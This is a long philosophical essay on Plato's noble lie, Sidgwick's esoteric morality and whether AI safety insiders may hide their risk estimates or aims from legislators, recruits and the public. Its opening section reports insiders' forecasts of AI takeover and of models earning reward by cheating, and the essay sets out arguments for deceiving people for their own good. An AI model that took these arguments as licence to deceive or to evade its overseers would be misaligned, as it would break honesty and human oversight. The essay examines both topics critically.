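# The Noble Lie, Esoteric Morality and Concealment by AI Safety Insiders

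## What is hidden, from whom, and by whom

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people who think they understand something important better than the public may hide it for the public's own good. In the *Republic*, Plato let the rulers of an ideal city tell a founding falsehood. It is known in English as the noble lie, a falsehood that rulers spread because they think it benefits the whole community. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, argued that someone who judges acts by the happiness they produce might have to keep parts of that morality secret. A moral view is called esoteric if, by its own standard, some people ought not to believe it or be taught it. The question now arises about some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence or work to make it safe. They see a serious chance that it will end in catastrophe, and their critics accuse some of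 them of hiding how worried they are or what they want done about it.

An insider is anyone with privileged knowledge of advanced AI, or with influence over it or over the movement to make it safe. Everyone else is an outsider. The clearest examples of insiders are laboratory leaders and their research staff, but the term also includes researchers at universities and nonprofits, the funders who pay for much of this work, and the policy advocates who present its conclusions to governments. Much of the money and many of the staff come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of effective altruism complain that its preoccupation with speculative futures distracts people from harms that AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

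Rank matters as well as knowledge. Leahy and Gabe, who campaign for a halt to the race towards human-level AI, direct their complaints mainly at leaders, funders and "major employees", meaning an organisation's first ten hires or anyone responsible for more than a tenth of its staff. They focus on these figures because people lower down defer to them and people outside watch them. An AI insider need not be keeping any secret. In *What's wrong with esoteric morality* (2021), the philosopher Michael Cholbi uses "insiders" more narrowly for the people who believe the secret moral theory, and "outsiders" for the people who ought not to believe it.

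### Why some insiders expect a catastrophe

Few people are further inside AI safety than Paul Christiano. He led work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people ask in the way they mean it. He later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a world in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and in which anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer the lectures are named after, was equally pessimistic on the same stage (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).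 A week later Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Christiano gives the argument behind the number in his interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He argues that AI abilities could climb very fast once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. He sees a one-in-three chance that, unless developers slow down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. He thinks no single method now available has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. Developers can stop models from earning reward by cheating, and can build better graders, but he expects these measures to work only for the next few generations of models. After that, the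 hope is that the AIs themselves will work out a solution. A laboratory that saw its models going wrong might also be unable to stop, because a rival could steal the models and carry on. Outsiders have little way of checking how easily a rival could do this. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and few people outside those companies could have known how far the intruders reached.

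The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there, accusing AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger puts the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

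These people are not a fair sample of everyone who knows the field. In May and June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* polled AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public on the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2100. If progress is slow, the figure for 2100 fell to 2%. Christiano's 10% for a single year is much higher, though he spoke some five months later and was estimating the chance of a takeover, which need not kill a tenth of humanity. In an earlier poll of AI researchers, half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but Scientific American criticised the way the poll framed the question. Responsible AI UK's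 *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted thousands of researchers' written answers by hand and found worries that were more varied and more immediate than extinction.

Experts and the public also disagree about the risk. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median member of the public gave 35%. So some insiders do hold alarming beliefs that most outsiders don't, but insiders who expect catastrophe often disagree with other insiders as well.

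### What there is to hide

An insider may hide an aim. A campaigner who asks legislators for a modest reporting rule may want the rule for its own sake or as a first step towards halting the most advanced research. The legislators would probably view the bill differently if they knew which. Sidgwick's secret, a moral principle, is close to a hidden aim, since outsiders who knew it would know what the insider is ultimately acting for.

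A risk belief is a person's judgement of how likely and how severe an AI catastrophe would be. Others who heard it could weigh it, discount it or reject it. They might give it extra weight because of who holds it, which is a large part of why anyone would hide it.

Anyone who learns a dangerous technical fact can use it to cause harm, whatever they think of its source. Instructions for making a pathogen are the standard example of an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm. In AI, Christiano's concerns about theft include the methods laboratories use to train more capable models. A thief could use these methods to race ahead of a developer that had slowed down for safety.

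The categories overlap. An insider might well regard his own risk estimate as an information hazard because he thinks it would start a panic or convince a rival government that the technology is worth seizing. Still, an alarming estimate can do harm only through what people decide to do after hearing it, whereas a stolen training method works even for a thief who has never heard of its inventor.

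### Four ways of hiding it

Suppose a policy adviser briefs legislators on AI. She privately thinks there is a 20% chance that, this century, AI will kill most people or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. She has four ways to keep that number to herself.

She can lie by telling a legislator that she thinks the risk is well under 1% when she believes it is higher. The most widely accepted definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is that to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. Because this definition depends on what the speaker believes, she has lied even if the real risk happens to be that low, while a colleague who sincerely says 1% and turns out to be disastrously wrong has not. She has also lied if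 the legislator sees through her, but she has not deceived anyone, because deception requires success.

She can mislead by omission, leaving something out so that the audience predictably comes to believe something false. When the legislator asks what worries her about AI, she mentions only forged videos and lost jobs. Both do worry her, and everything she says is true, but the legislator leaves thinking that she does not expect a catastrophe. Philosophers call a true statement made in order to deceive a palter. In the encyclopedia's example, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She had a date with the former boyfriend the night before, but she replies, accurately, that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks.

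She can be reticent, saying less than she believes without asserting anything false. For example, she might send the legislator four pages on how companies should report security breaches. The pages give no estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which the legislator had not asked for, and nothing in them suggests that she thinks the danger is small.

Or she can practise open secrecy, which means withholding something while saying that she is doing so and under what rule. When the legislator asks for her number, she replies that she has one but does not give it out, because her employer's rule is that staff brief on policy options and leave forecasts to others. The legislator then knows that she is withholding a number, and can ask someone else or object to the rule.

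Reticence is hard to distinguish from misleading by omission, because the adviser asserts nothing false in either case. The difference depends on what her readers will predictably conclude, and so on what they expected to hear from her. A reader who takes the four pages as a memo about security breaches forms no false belief from them. Another reader may know her as the person who would raise the alarm if there were cause, and may take her silence as reassurance. If she could have foreseen that, the four pages mislead him even if she didn't mean them to, although many philosophers reserve the word "deceive" for what people do on purpose.

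Some people use "lie" more broadly. Leahy and Gabe count hiding one's beliefs as lying whenever it predictably leaves people believing something false, and some scholars count withholding information with intent to deceive. The most popular reply to Leahy and Gabe's post on the Effective Altruism Forum was that most people would call such conduct misleading, perhaps dishonest, but not a lie. Calling it misleading by omission leaves open how bad it is. The encyclopedia's entry also defines the terms without addressing whether lying is worse than other deception.

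What a person wants to hide also limits how she can hide it. Open secrecy works fairly well for a technical fact, because a researcher can announce that she has found a dangerous method and will not describe it, and the announcement gives a thief little to work with. It works less well for an estimate, because an adviser who says she has a number but would rather not share it more or less reveals that the number is not comforting. It works worst for an aim, since few legislators would go on trusting an advocate who admitted to a goal she would not name.

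### Who is listening

The adviser's listener has so far been a legislator, which matters because he acts on what she says. If he believes she puts the risk below 1%, he may vote down a safety bill, and the result binds millions of people who never heard of her. The stakes are more personal for a recruit deciding whether to join a laboratory or leave a settled career for safety research. The recruit may decide differently on hearing 20% rather than 1%, and cannot easily get the years back. With recruits, concealment can also run in the opposite direction, since an insider who privately thinks the danger is slight could exaggerate it to fill a vacancy.

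Colleagues use one another's estimates to form their own. If ten researchers each think the risk is 20% and none says so, each may assume the other nine are unworried, though nobody has lied. The public is the largest audience and mostly cannot ask questions in return. Insiders can still lie to it, because under the standard definition a lie may be addressed to a general audience, as a false newspaper report is. Warnings that Coxon, an insider, posted on social media reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

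Some audiences also have more right to an answer than others. Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about the risks, and Anthropic, preparing to sell shares in October 2026, filed a prospectus with more than 90 pages of them. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that they include the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anyone may read the prospectus, but nobody has to give job candidates a similar list of risks when interviewing them.

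### Consequences, and how to decide

An insider can always wonder whether an audience would act better if it heard less. This thought comes easily to consequentialists. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, and utilitarianism is the version that counts only well-being. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that most consequentialists offer their view as a standard for judging whether an act is right, not as a method for deciding what to do. Similarly, an investor may judge investments by total return but do best by buying an index fund instead of trying to pick the investments that will return the most.

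People who try to work out all the consequences of an act often get them wrong, and the attempt takes time. For these reasons, Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should recommend deciding mainly by rules. The adviser might hold that only consequences make an act right and still follow a strict rule of answering legislators truthfully, because she distrusts her own guesses about what a legislator will do with the number. A colleague with the same standard might trust his guesses and decide afresh in every meeting, so knowing that someone is a consequentialist isn't enough to tell whether she will say what she thinks.

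The gap between standard and method also does not require anyone to keep a secret. Cholbi distinguishes indirect moral theories from esoteric ones. Under an indirect theory, everyone may believe the true standard, even though they often do better to decide by simpler rules, just as a golfer can read about physics at home and ignore it on the course. Under an esoteric theory, some people ought not to believe the standard, and those who do believe it have a motive to keep the evidence from the rest.

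## Plato's case for a founding falsehood

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates designs a perfectly just city in conversation with Plato's brothers Adeimantus and Glaucon. A small group of rulers governs the city, soldiers called auxiliaries defend it and enforce the rulers' decisions, and farmers and craftsmen feed and equip everyone. The rulers and auxiliaries together are the guardians. Socrates says the city must prize truth, but he returns to the usefulness of falsehood four times in the first five books, and the last time he has the rulers run a rigged lottery.

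### Falsehood in the soul and falsehood in words

In Book 2 Socrates is deciding which stories children may hear. The poets showed gods disguising themselves to trick mortals, so he asks whether a god would ever deceive anyone. He separates falsehood in the soul from falsehood in words. A person has a falsehood in the soul when he is unknowingly wrong about the things that matter most, a condition Socrates says everyone hates and nobody would willingly accept. A falsehood in words is only a copy of this, and it is sometimes useful. People can use it against enemies, or as a kind of medicine to stop a friend who is about to do wrong out of madness or folly. They can also use it in stories about the distant past, where nobody knows what happened, by making the false as much like the truth as possible. A god has no need for any of these uses, because he knows the past, fears no enemy and has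 no friends who are mad or foolish.

The phrase "the things that matter most" is unclear. Plato believed in Forms, perfect and unchanging patterns, such as Beauty itself, which ordinary things only resemble. If Socrates means that everyone hates to be wrong about the Forms, then nearly the whole city suffers from the worst kind of falsehood, because only philosophers come to know the Forms. Baima (2017), in *Republic 382a–d*, argues that Socrates is talking about false beliefs about how to live. Socrates has just been complaining that the poets set a bad example by showing gods who wrong one another, and he tells Adeimantus that he is not saying anything grand.

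Baima bases this on Socrates' remark that nobody should tell the young and the foolish stories of the gods' crimes, even if the stories were true. A child who believes that he should copy the gods, and that the gods are unjust, will conclude that he should be unjust. If he is told instead that the gods are always just, he will conclude that he should be just, which is right whatever the gods have done. So Baima thinks a lie does people good only when it gives them true beliefs about how to live or helps them keep the ones they have.

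This would limit what a ruler could say. He could give the citizens a false history, but he could not teach them that injustice pays, however much the city might gain. The limit works only as well as he understands how people should live, since a ruler with mistaken moral beliefs would teach them in good faith.

### A medicine that only rulers may prescribe

In Book 3 Socrates returns to the comparison with medicine. Just as people leave drugs to doctors, they should leave falsehood to the rulers, who alone may lie to enemies or citizens for the good of the city. A private person who lies to the rulers does something at least as bad as a patient who misleads his doctor or a sailor who misleads the pilot about the state of the ship. A ruler who catches a craftsman lying will punish him for bringing in a practice that could wreck the city. The rulers thus need to hear the truth from everyone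 below them, but they decide how much of it to share with them.

In a note to his translation, Paul Shorey remarks that a cynic might think here of Cleon, the Athenian politician, who in a comedy by Aristophanes pleads that he stole for the good of the city. Socrates would answer that Cleon is not a doctor, and that a doctor is entitled to prescribe because he knows what the drug does. The comparison is weaker on the patient's side, because a patient usually knows that he is taking medicine and can notice whether he recovers, while a citizen who believes a useful falsehood doesn't know that anyone is treating him.

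Socrates also limits who the doctors may be. He chooses the rulers from among the older guardians, after watching them since childhood to see whether they keep the conviction that they must do what is best for the city. People lose true beliefs against their will, he says, when they forget them, when a clever argument persuades them otherwise, or when pain, pleasure or fear changes their minds. The founders therefore set the young guardians tasks in which they might forget the conviction or let someone talk them out of it. They also put them through hardship and expose them to terrors and then to pleasures, as trainers lead colts into noise to see whether they bolt. Only those who pass every test as children, as youths and as adults may rule.

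### Birth from the earth, and the metals

After choosing the rulers, Socrates asks how the founders might contrive "one noble lie" that would persuade the rulers themselves if possible, and failing that the rest of the city. He is embarrassed to tell it, and Glaucon has to coax it out of him. The founders will tell the citizens that their upbringing and education were a kind of dream, and that all that time they were really under the ground, where the earth was forming them along with their weapons and equipment. When they were finished, the story continues, the earth sent them up, so they must defend the land as their mother and treat their fellow citizens as brothers.

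Glaucon says it is no wonder Socrates was bashful about such a lie. Socrates tells him the rest of the story, in which the citizens are all brothers, but the god who made them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the auxiliaries, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Children mostly take after their parents, though a golden father may have a silver son, and silver parents a golden child. The god's first and chief command to the rulers is to watch for which metal each child has. If their own sons have bronze or iron in them, the rulers must send them down without pity to the craftsmen or farmers. If a farmer's child has gold or silver, they must honour and promote him. They will cite an oracle that the city will fall when a man of iron or bronze guards it.

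Socrates asks whether there is any way to get people to believe this story. Glaucon thinks the first generation never will, but their sons and later generations might. Socrates replies that even that would help, because it would make them care more for the city and for one another.

Socrates, speaking as founder, is lying, because he wants the citizens to think they grew up underground and knows that nobody did. But if the tale also convinces the rulers, they tell no lie when they repeat it to their soldiers and farmers. They lie only in the fallback case, where everyone believes it except them. Whether the rulers are honest can also depend on the translator's choice of verb. Shorey's version has them "alleging" that there is an oracle, while the translation that Gonda quotes in *A New Interpretation of the Noble Lie* has them "believing" it.

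### The rigged lottery

There is no such doubt about Book 5, where Plato turns to breeding. The guardians have no private families, and Socrates wants the best men to sleep with the best women as often as possible, and the worst with the worst as seldom as possible. He argues for this by asking Glaucon how he breeds his hunting dogs. The rulers, he says, will need "considerable use of falsehood and deception" for their subjects' benefit. They will hold festivals at which couples pair off by lot, and fix the draw so that an inferior man blames his luck and not the rulers. Young men who fight well will win more chances to sleep with women, as a reward and as a pretext for having them father more children. Officials will take the babies away and raise the children of the good. They will secretly dispose of the children of inferior parents and any born with defects. When mothers come to nurse,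 the officials will do everything they can to stop them from recognising their own babies.

Only the rulers may know how all this works because, Socrates says, the other guardians would quarrel if they knew. The rulers knowingly deceive the soldiers who live alongside them, both about sex and about the soldiers' own children. Yet the lottery arguably passes the test that Baima finds in Book 2. A man who blames chance for his bad draw has a false belief about how the lots are drawn, but his beliefs about how to live may be as sound as before. If that test is people's only protection against a well-meaning ruler, they are poorly protected.

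### The argument in steps

Plato never sets out his case in one place, but a reader can assemble it from these passages:

1. Nobody may give another person a false belief about how to live, because it always harms the one who holds it.
2. Other falsehoods are like drugs, and do good or harm depending on who uses them and how.
3. Only people who know what is good for the city, and who put it before their own interests, can use them well.
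4. The rulers are such people, and nobody else in the city is.
5. The city will break up unless its citizens care for one another as family and accept the place that suits their abilities.
6. The truth would not bring this about. Most people cannot follow the reasons that persuade a philosopher, and the guardians would fight if they knew how the rulers paired them.
7. Well-chosen falsehoods would bring it about, and would leave people's beliefs about how to live true.

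It follows that the rulers, and only the rulers, may tell such falsehoods to the citizens for the good of the whole city.

The sixth premise has the least support. Plato gives a believable reason for hiding the lottery, but for the founding tale he says only that it would do good, which does not show that an honest account would fail. Someone could explain to the citizens that they depend on one another and that the city gives each job to whoever does it best.

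Baima infers from Plato's image of the cave, in Book 7, that philosophers must guide everyone else partly by telling falsehoods. Prisoners have spent their lives in a cave watching shadows on a wall, and when a man who has seen daylight comes back and tries to free them, they would kill him if they could. But according to Rowett, in *Why the Philosopher Kings will believe the Noble Lie*, that scene describes a city like the Athens that executed Socrates, where philosophers do not rule. Later in Book 7 the philosophers go back down to govern the ideal city, whose people have grown up under good laws and good teachers, and Socrates calls that city awake. If Rowett is right about the setting, the prisoners' hostility is poor evidence that the truth would fail in the ideal city.

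### Lie, fiction or metaphor

The Greek phrase is *gennaion pseudos*. *Pseudos* covers anything false, from a deliberate lie to an honest mistake, so translators have also used "falsehood" and "fiction". The classicist Francis Cornford chose "bold flight of invention", which hardly sounds like deception. Shorey writes "noble lie" but, one line later, has Glaucon ask what kind of "fiction" Socrates means. *Gennaios* literally means well-born. Here it can mean noble or grand, because of the lie's purpose, but in everyday speech it could also mean "thorough", which would make the phrase mean a whopping lie. Malcolm Schofield, in *The Noble Lie* (2007), thinks "lie" is exactly right. He reads the tale as a charter myth, a story that gives a people its identity. One part of it makes the citizens natural brothers, and the other makes their division into classes the work of a god.

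Rowett thinks the rulers will believe the tale because it is true, though not literally. She argues that the "birth" in it is the moment when young people leave school and become adult citizens, at about eighteen or twenty. Plato says elsewhere that dreaming is mistaking a likeness for the real thing, and children brought up on fine stories, without philosophy, are dreaming in this sense. A ruler who has gone on to study the Forms will recognise her schooldays as an underground dream. The metals stand for the abilities that pupils show by the end of their education. Rowett suggests that Socrates blushes mainly because he is proposing to abolish inherited rank in front of well-born Athenians, not because he is lying.

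This reading explains better than its rivals why Socrates wants to persuade the rulers first. Rowett accepts the drawback that ordinary citizens will believe the tale without ever learning what it is a metaphor for. A ruler who repeats it to a farmer, knowing that he will take it more simply than she does, may believe every word as she understands it and still leave him with a false picture.

Gonda points out that Socrates promises one lie but then makes two claims, that the citizens were born from the earth and that their souls contain different metals. He argues that only the first is the lie, because Glaucon calls the story a falsehood after hearing only that part, and because some citizens in the ideal city really are fitter to rule than others. But Socrates responds by telling Glaucon to hear the rest of the story, as though the lie were still going on, and nobody has metal in his soul.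 Gonda is more persuasive when he argues that every real state does something similar. Countries "naturalise" immigrants, as if a legal procedure could give someone a new birth, and rulers from the pharaohs to modern democrats justify their power by a principle above daily politics.

Nardi (2025), in *Platone e lo ψεῦδος nella Repubblica*, compares the tale with the poems Plato took it from. In the legend of Cadmus, the Phoenician who founded the Greek city of Thebes, armed men spring from a dragon's teeth sown in the ground. Plato keeps the armed men and drops Cadmus, the dragon and the teeth. The poet Hesiod described five successive races, most of them named after metals, that on the whole got worse. Plato cuts the race of heroes, has the others live side by side as brothers, and lets parents of one metal have children of another. Nardi concludes that Plato was rewriting traditional poetry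 to educate the guardians and to warn them that the city can decay if they neglect their duty. That would put the tale among the stories about the distant past that Socrates allowed in Book 2.

### Popper's charge

The philosopher Karl Popper rejected this kind of defence. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he argued, as Rowett summarises him, that Plato meant to trick people into accepting a class system by passing it off as natural. Popper called the myth racist propaganda with no truth in it.

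Plato's defenders have good answers to the racial part of the charge. The god's first command is that rulers demote their own sons, which a propagandist for a hereditary class would hardly write. The rulers also own almost nothing, so they lack the usual rewards of a ruling class. Rowett adds that the rulers are to grade young people by ability, regardless of parentage, and that the arrangements in Book 5 keep guardians from knowing which children are theirs. She reads the myth as an attack on privilege by birth, and says that Popper's reading has no support in the text.

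That is too strong, because Socrates says that children will mostly resemble their parents, and he sets up a breeding programme. Gonda notes that the oracle threatens the city with ruin if the rulers fail to demote an unworthy child of their own, but attaches no penalty to overlooking a farmer's gifted child. Scholars also disagree about whether farmers' children get the schooling that would bring out the gold in them. In 1949 George Hourani argued that only the guardians' children do, which would make promotion from below nearly impossible. Rowett replies that this would defeat Plato's own scheme, so it is more charitable to suppose that all children start school together. That is a reasonable way to read Plato, but it does not show that he said so.

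A milder version of Popper's complaint, which does not depend on race, is that the falsehoods teach people to overlook the rulers' part in decisions about their lives. A farmer whose son the rulers have classed as bronze has only their word for it, and the myth tells him that a god put the bronze there. A soldier who keeps losing the lottery blames his luck, although the rulers decide who wins. Schwartz, in *Falsehood and Lies in Plato's Political Thought*, goes further and argues that the first half of the tale protects the philosophers' own legitimacy by making their upbringing look like a work of nature, which hides the falsehoods that went into it. Bernard Williams made a related complaint about utilitarians who would keep their morality to an elite.

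### What the licence to lie depends on

The rulers' licence to lie depends on their training, not only on their office. Socrates grants it before he has explained how the city will choose them or how they will live, but he says that it is wrong to lie to "rulers of that kind". Without their long education and its tests, the fourth premise would be false and the comparison with doctors would fail, because the rulers would be like people giving out a strong drug without knowing the dose. Their education also gives them a reason to lie sparingly. As Baima notes, Socrates says later that philosophers must hate falsehood, and people who dislike lying will presumably lie only when they have to. Anyone who borrows Plato's argument today, in an AI laboratory or elsewhere, needs a substitute for that training.

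Plato bans the guardians from owning property because Socrates will not guarantee that education is enough to stop them treating the citizens as badly trained sheepdogs treat a flock. The ban is not aimed only at those who may lie, since it also covers the auxiliaries, who have no licence to do so. The guardians may own nothing beyond necessities, they eat together, and they receive just enough food and supplies to last the year. If they acquire land, houses and money of their own, Socrates says, they will become the citizens' enemies and masters. A ruler with land to leave to his son would also have a motive to see gold in him, and nobody could tell an honest misjudgement from a bribe. The third premise requires rulers who put the city first, and the ban does much to keep them that way. The founding tale in turn helps to keep the ban in place, because the founders tell the guardians that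 they have divine gold in their souls and so have no need of the human kind.

Plato doesn't expect the safeguards to last. In Book 8 the rulers mismanage the breeding, and the next generation is worse at telling the metals apart. Unfit people rise, the rulers quarrel, and eventually, as Gonda notes, the golden class enslaves the iron and bronze. The scheme has no way to take the licence to lie away from rulers who no longer deserve it, and the people they lie to would struggle to notice the change. The farmers cannot judge whether a ruler still understands justice, though they can see how he lives, because Socrates requires every guardian's house and storeroom to be open to anyone who wants to enter.

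## Sidgwick's case for keeping some moral truths secret

Plato allows his rulers to invent the city's history and rig its lottery but, if Baima reads him correctly, not to give anyone a false belief about how to live. Henry Sidgwick went further, arguing that a utilitarian might do well to leave most people with mistaken beliefs about right and wrong, because those beliefs would make them behave better.

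Sidgwick was an unlikely defender of secrecy. In 1869 he resigned his fellowship at Trinity College, Cambridge, because it required him to subscribe to the Church of England's Thirty-Nine Articles and he could no longer do so in good conscience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004), he did a good deal of the thinking behind his main book while deciding whether to resign. In 1867 he had sent a draft pamphlet on the question to John Stuart Mill, who replied that nobody had worked out rationally what the exceptions to the duty of truth should be, and urged him to try. Sidgwick still refused to profess a creed he disbelieved, but he apparently came to think that further open attacks on organised religion would not make people happier, and he stopped telling the public what he thought was wrong with the creed.

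### Exceptions that only a few can make

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick starts from the rules of ordinary morality, such as telling the truth, keeping promises and obeying the law. He compares these rules to a machine, built up over centuries, that produces much of people's happiness and that no philosopher could have designed. So although utilitarians have no reason to think the rules sacred, they will normally keep them and teach them to others.

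Sidgwick thinks a utilitarian will be slow to tamper with established moral rules, because it is easier to destroy a rule than to replace it with a better one. The better rule may be too subtle for most people to follow, and someone who openly breaks the old one weakens respect for all the others. He also weakens his own moral habits, since much of people's will to behave well comes from knowing that their neighbours share their moral judgments.

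Some exceptions cause no such trouble, because everyone could adopt them. Suppose a man lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. Lies normally do harm by misleading the listener and by making people trust one another less. Here, misleading the questioner is good, and distrust of what people say about their votes helps keep the ballot secret. These reasons hold for every voter, so the utilitarian has found a more complicated rule about truth-telling and would be glad if everyone followed it.

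Some exceptions to moral rules do good only while few people make them. Sidgwick compares them to crossing a bridge that would collapse under an army but can safely carry a single traveller. A community may need most people to keep a rule and still gain when a few occasionally break it. Sidgwick notices that this seems to conflict with Kant's principle that a person should act only on a maxim he could will everyone to follow. He answers by including the rarity in the maxim. The traveller's maxim would be to cross when few others are crossing, and he can will everyone to follow that.

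Ordinary opinion already accepts one exception of this sort. If everyone stayed celibate, humanity would die out, which Sidgwick says would be the greatest crime a utilitarian could conceive of. Yet nobody blames a bachelor, because plenty of other people want to marry. Sidgwick recognises that lying is different. A bachelor can defend his choice publicly, because telling everyone that celibacy is permissible doesn't weaken their desire to marry. But telling everyone that they may lie when they like would weaken the feeling that lying is wrong, and the utilitarian liar relies on that feeling to keep everyone else truthful.

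### From the exception to the secret

The utilitarian therefore has to ask who will hear of his act and what they will do as a result. He has to ask the same about recommending, teaching and blaming, because these are also acts with consequences. Hooker points out in *Publicity in morality* that anyone who judges every act by its consequences, including these, is committed to Sidgwick's conclusions.

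Sidgwick describes four cases. It may be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly. It may be right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. An act that would be wrong in public may be right if the agent can keep it fairly secret. And if he can reasonably expect perfect secrecy, it may be right for him to do what he should not recommend even to a friend.

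Sidgwick admits that this is paradoxical, since most people think that hiding a bad act makes it no better. But he thinks their opinion is useful. Disapproval can restrain only the acts that people hear about, so a general belief that secrecy can excuse an act would encourage everyone to hide their misdeeds, and hiding things gets people used to lying. He concludes that a utilitarian should want most people to keep their opinion, and that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric".

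If the doctrine proves hard to hide, Sidgwick would like ordinary opinion to reject it. He even says that a utilitarian may reasonably want "the vulgar" to keep away from utilitarianism altogether, because its calculations are so indefinite and complicated that ordinary people would probably handle them badly.

Sidgwick thought this doctrine should be kept quiet, yet he published it in a book that went through five editions in his lifetime. He may have expected that few people would read that far into a long treatise, or that those who did would reject the doctrine. He also wrote in his preface that he wanted to put practical results aside and study the methods of moral reasoning for their own sake.

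Sidgwick also accepted that contradictory opinions about the same act can both be useful. It may be best for A to do something and for B, C and D to blame him for it. A utilitarian onlooker cannot sincerely join in the blame, but he may leave it unchallenged. Sidgwick's example is rebellion. Most people think rebellions are sometimes necessary, but also that governments should put them down hard, because otherwise people would rebel without good cause. Governments can do that only if a strong body of opinion regards rebels as wicked and not merely as having miscalculated their chances.

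### What has to be true

Sidgwick thought that a conscientious person would very rarely be sure enough to act this way. Several conditions must be met at once. The exception must do more good than keeping the rule would, even counting the damage to the agent's own honesty. The agent must be a good judge of this, and Sidgwick has in mind people with exceptional qualities of "intellect, temperament, or character". Everyone else must keep following the rule for reasons that his example will not weaken, and the exception must stay secret.

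How reliable the secrecy must be depends on the stakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lie would do 10 units of good, and that its discovery would do 1,000 units of harm by weakening people's trust in one another. The lie is worth telling only if the chance of discovery is below 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 0.5% when it is really 2% will expect a net gain of 5 units, but the lie will on average do a net harm of 10. Hardly anyone can tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, and someone who wants to tell the lie will tend to believe the lower figure.

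Plato's founders at least tested the people they would trust with such judgements. In Sidgwick's argument, each person decides for himself whether he belongs to the enlightened few, and if he keeps his secret, nobody else can tell him if he is wrong. Sidgwick saw part of this difficulty. When a profession relaxes a moral rule for its own members, he says, the change mostly serves their convenience rather than the community. He expected an enlightened utilitarian either to argue openly for the looser rule or, more often, to make the profession follow the ordinary one.

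Sidgwick also thought that secrecy would become unnecessary if everyone were an enlightened utilitarian. Nobody could then excuse a lie by counting on others to be more scrupulous, since the others would reason the same way. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer made a similar point on The Joe Walker Podcast (*Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, 2023). A utilitarian who has promised to meet you at noon may skip the meeting to do something more useful, but if you are a utilitarian too, you will want him to do so. In a partly utilitarian society, people who lost faith in the rules might start looking after only themselves. Singer agreed with Walker that trust would fall as utilitarians became more common and recover once nearly everyone was a utilitarian.

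### Who may know the standard

Two well-known utilitarian theories are indirect in Cholbi's sense, so nobody has to keep the real standard secret. Mill compared secondary principles, the simple rules people live by, to the almanac sailors carry so they don't have to do the astronomy at sea. Any sailor may still learn the astronomy. R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, described two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people act on principles they learned early and feel strongly about. At the critical level, when they have time to reflect, they ask which principles are worth having and what to do when two conflict.

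Hare's view would become esoteric if one group did all the critical thinking, taught everyone else the principles, and kept its reasons to itself.

Some consequentialists doubt that indirect morality is always enough. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, agree that most people should follow known rules and work on their characters instead of calculating. But people who learn that they may break a rule for the greater good will probably also break it for their own good. So it might not work to tell them that the aim is to do the most good and that they will achieve it better by not thinking about it, and the aim itself may have to stay secret.

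Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considered a more extreme possibility than Sidgwick did. Perhaps everyone would be better off if people believed that stealing was wrong in itself and felt remorse whenever they stole. If the same went for the rest of morality, a consequentialist might conclude that everyone, himself included, should stop believing consequentialism. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if, supposing it is true, people ought to believe some other theory. People can't drop a belief merely because dropping it would be useful, so he imagines that everyone undergoes hypnosis, forgets having done so, and hides the process from future historians. A completely self-effacing theory would leave nobody who knew the truth, whereas in Sidgwick's case a few people still know it.

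Parfit doubted that it would ever be wise to go that far. If everyone forgot why they held their new morality, and the world then changed so that this morality made nuclear war more likely, nobody would have a reason to revise it. As a precaution, he says, a few people should go on believing consequentialism and keep convincing evidence of the self-deception. They would produce the evidence only if the common morality became disastrous, and people would then stop believing in it. These few would need no special status. They have a much smaller role than Sidgwick's enlightened utilitarians, who act on what they know while everyone else follows the rules.

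A consequentialist can also avoid secrecy by changing the theory. Under what Parfit calls Collective Consequentialism, people ought to believe whichever morality would have the best results if everyone believed it. Since this morality is the same for everyone, there is no separate one for a few people to keep secret.

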